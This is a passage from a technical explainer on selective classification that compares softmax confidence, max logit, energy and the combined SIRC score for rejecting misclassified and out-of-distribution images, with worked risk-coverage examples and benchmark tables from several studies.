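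If P always equals the true probability that the answer is right, no score can beat MSP at this task. The expected error rate among accepted inputs is then the average of 1 − P, and accepting the inputs with the highest P minimises it. P doesn't have to be accurate, as long as inputs with a higher P are more likely to be classified correctly. Xia and Bouganis make a related argument, that softmax scores should work well here because training fits the softmax to the probability of each class given the input.

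This argument doesn't apply to OOD inputs, for which every answer is wrong whatever the value of P. If errors on ID and OOD inputs are equally bad, the ideal score is the probability that the input is ID multiplied by the probability that the answer is right given that the input is ID. When nearly all inputs are ID, the first factor is close to 1 and the ideal ranking is close to MSP's. As OOD inputs become more common, evidence about whether an input is ID matters more.

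### The risk-coverage curve

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes how rejecting more inputs reduces the risk but also the coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off as the threshold changes.

Suppose a classifier's answers to five inputs, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

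| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The area under the curve, AURC, is the average of the last column, or 19.7%. Lower is better. If the first wrong answer moved up two places to the top of the ranking, AURC would rise to 49.7%, because the risk at the lowest coverage would then be 100%.

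Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives such confident mistakes too much weight. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another that was more accurate and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A few confident mistakes caused the reversal, many of them on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides by the total number of inputs, so the same move in the five-input example raises the result only from 16% to 24%.

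### Tests on familiar inputs

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested misclassification detection on the same kinds of network they used for OOD detection. Scores computed from softmax probabilities, particularly GEN and MSP, performed best on both VGG-13 and the fine-tuned ViTs. Learned confidence outputs were also among the best on VGG-13. Energy and max logit were the most consistent top performers for near-OOD detection on VGG-13, but they did not perform best at detecting its misclassifications.

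Jaeger and colleagues had already found this split with their 2022 benchmark, FD-Shifts. They created it because researchers tested misclassification and OOD detectors separately, although both are meant to catch a classifier's failures. None of the methods they tested beat softmax confidence across the full range of failures. The benchmark included max logit but not energy.

Traub and colleagues recomputed the FD-Shifts results with AUGRC. The table gives their figures for the convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000. The Tiny ImageNet columns show how well each score separates new classes from correctly classified ID images.

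| Training data | Wrong answers, MSP | Wrong answers, max logit | Tiny ImageNet, MSP | Tiny ImageNet, max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 5.56 | 154 | 150 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 203 | 195 |
| SVHN | 3.44 | 3.97 | 48.6 | 46.6 |

MSP is better at catching wrong answers on all three datasets, and max logit is better at catching Tiny ImageNet images. The CIFAR-100 row partly compares different networks, because the researchers chose dropout for max logit but not for MSP. MSP was also better at catching wrong answers on wildlife photographs (48.0 against 60.3) and on a 13-category version of ImageNet (6.86 against 9.28), where both scores used the same dropout setting. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets, but it never put max logit ahead of MSP at catching wrong answers.

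MSP and max logit tied on the sixth dataset, CAMELYON, which has two classes, tissue with a tumour and tissue without. With two classes, these scores can rank inputs differently only if the mean logit varies between inputs, so it probably varied little in these networks.

### Both kinds of failure on the same networks

Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50, a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet-200, with five training runs for each. They measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, and right answers from the images in nine OOD datasets. Here FPR95 is the share of inputs wrongly accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers. The ResNet-50 results were:

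| Score | AUROC, wrong answers | AUROC, OOD | FPR95, wrong answers | FPR95, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41 | 91.00 | 52.13 | 43.25 |
| Max logit | 83.21 | 92.33 | 65.16 | 34.15 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 92.06 | 69.79 | 35.32 |

MSP's AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 7 to 8 points higher than that of energy or max logit, a gap far larger than the variation between training runs. Energy does worse than max logit, as expected if mistakes tend to have larger remainders. The order is the same for the other two networks, with similar gaps.

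Max logit and energy lead MSP only slightly in OOD AUROC. Energy's average lead comes entirely from two of the nine datasets, random noise and slides of colorectal tissue. On DenseNet-121, MSP has the highest average AUROC for OOD inputs as well as for wrong answers.

The usual OOD test can make energy look more useful for a system that abstains than it is. Xia and Bouganis found that energy improved on MSP in that test mainly by moving the scores of wrong answers closer to those of right ones. That helps in the OOD test but makes wrong answers harder to reject.

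### How the share of OOD inputs changes the choice

Let w be the share of OOD inputs among everything the system should reject. If we pick a random right answer and a random input to reject, the second is OOD with probability w. The combined AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

AUROC = (1 − w) × AUROC on wrong answers + w × AUROC on OOD inputs.

The ResNet-50 figures give the following results.

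| OOD share of inputs to reject, w | MSP | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4 | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| 50% | 90.7 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| 80% | 90.9 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| 90% | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| 100% | 91.0 | 92.3 | 92.1 |

Max logit overtakes MSP when w reaches 84%, and energy does so at 89%. These are shares of the inputs to reject, not of all inputs. If a fraction q of all inputs is OOD and the classifier gets a fraction e of ID inputs wrong, then

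w = q / [q + (1 − q)e].

This ResNet-50 misclassifies 19% of ID images, so OOD inputs would have to make up 51% of all inputs before max logit had a better AUROC than MSP, and 60% before energy did. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of OOD inputs would be enough. With an error rate of 2% and the same AUROCs, max logit would overtake MSP when about 10% of inputs were OOD.

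The crossover also depends on the measure. FPR95 combines in the same way, because its threshold depends only on the right answers. On FPR95, max logit overtakes MSP when w is 59%, and energy does so at 69%. With an error rate of 19%, these crossovers come when OOD inputs make up 21% and 30% of all inputs. The crossover also moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, if accepting an OOD input is twice as bad as accepting a wrong answer, each OOD input counts as two in w.

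There may be no crossover if the OOD inputs closely resemble the training data. On images from ImageNet classes similar to the 200 used in training, the ResNet-50's AUROC was 85.6% for MSP, 82.7% for max logit and 82.0% for energy. MSP is therefore better at any value of w. When Xia and Bouganis varied the OOD share directly, energy also did worse than MSP at every share on a group of four closer OOD datasets, but it did better on a more distant group when OOD inputs were common.

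### Adding a second signal to softmax confidence

Xia and Bouganis designed a combined score, SIRC, to keep MSP's ability to catch mistakes while improving OOD detection. With MSP as its main component, it is

SIRC = −(1 − P) × {1 + exp[−b(S − a)]},

where S is a second signal that tends to be lower for OOD inputs. They set a to three standard deviations below the mean of S on ID data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation.

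The factor in braces increases the classifier's doubt, 1 − P, when S is unusually low. The factor is 1.05 when S is at its mean, 2 when S is three standard deviations below the mean, and 8.4 when S is five below. An input with a P of 0.95 and an S five standard deviations below the mean ranks about the same as one with a P of 0.60 and an S at the mean. When S is high, the factor approaches 1 and SIRC ranks inputs almost exactly as MSP does. If P rounds to exactly 1, the doubt is zero and S has no effect.

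One choice of S is the sum of the absolute feature values. Another is the negative of the *residual*, which is the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation in the training data. Neither by itself helps separate right from wrong answers.

On ResNet-50, SIRC with MSP and the residual had an AUROC of 90.43% for detecting wrong answers, which matched MSP, and 92.56% for detecting OOD inputs, which beat MSP, max logit and energy. However, random-noise inputs account for more than 60% of its average OOD gain over MSP, and it did not improve on MSP for the ImageNet classes similar to those used in training.

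Using negative softmax entropy instead of MSP as the main component raised the OOD AUROC to 93.36% and lowered the AUROC on wrong answers to 90.13%. By the mixture formula, this version has a better AUROC than plain MSP when OOD inputs make up more than about 11% of the inputs to reject. It also beat max logit and energy at both tasks on the other two networks.

A bad second signal harms SIRC less than it harms a simple sum. On colonoscopy images, the residual had an AUROC of only 38%. Adding a residual term to energy, as ViM does, raised FPR95 from 14.2% to 44.6%. Adding the residual to entropy through SIRC raised it only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

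### One score or two thresholds

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates scores on wrong answers and OOD inputs together. Its AURC counts every accepted OOD input as an error but measures coverage over ID inputs only. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and for a DeiT-B vision transformer trained on ImageNet. SIRC combines MSP with the residual.

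| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| Max logit | 203.9 | 346.3 | 303.4 | 157.4 |
| Energy | 205.8 | 345.8 | 355.9 | 214.4 |
| SIRC | 198.9 | 354.7 | 245.2 | 102.9 |

Energy and max logit beat MSP only on the CIFAR-100 far-OOD test. On ImageNet, energy's AURC is more than twice MSP's in the far-OOD test, and SIRC is slightly worse than MSP in both tests. The standard DeiT recipe includes mixup and label smoothing, which may make large logits less reliable as a sign that an input is familiar, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

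Li and colleagues also propose using two scores with separate thresholds and accepting an input only if both scores are high enough. For the three invented inputs from earlier, requiring a P of at least 0.9 rejects the ambiguous input, and requiring an energy score of at least 7 rejects the weak one, leaving only the clear input. Neither score can do this alone, because MSP ranks the weak input above the clear one and energy ranks the ambiguous input above the clear one.

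Adding an energy threshold to MSP lowered AURC from 368.1 to 342.0 on CIFAR-100 far-OOD, but only from 98.2 to 97.8 on ImageNet far-OOD. The combined results use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data at each coverage. They can never be worse than MSP alone, because the energy threshold can be set low enough to have no effect.

Choosing the thresholds in advance makes the test fairer. Li and colleagues did this for MSP and ReAct, the version of energy that caps large feature values. They chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested with handwritten digits in its place. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. F1 was 24.4% with MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have given 30.3% with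 ReAct alone and 31.9% with both, so better thresholds would have helped more than adding the second score did.
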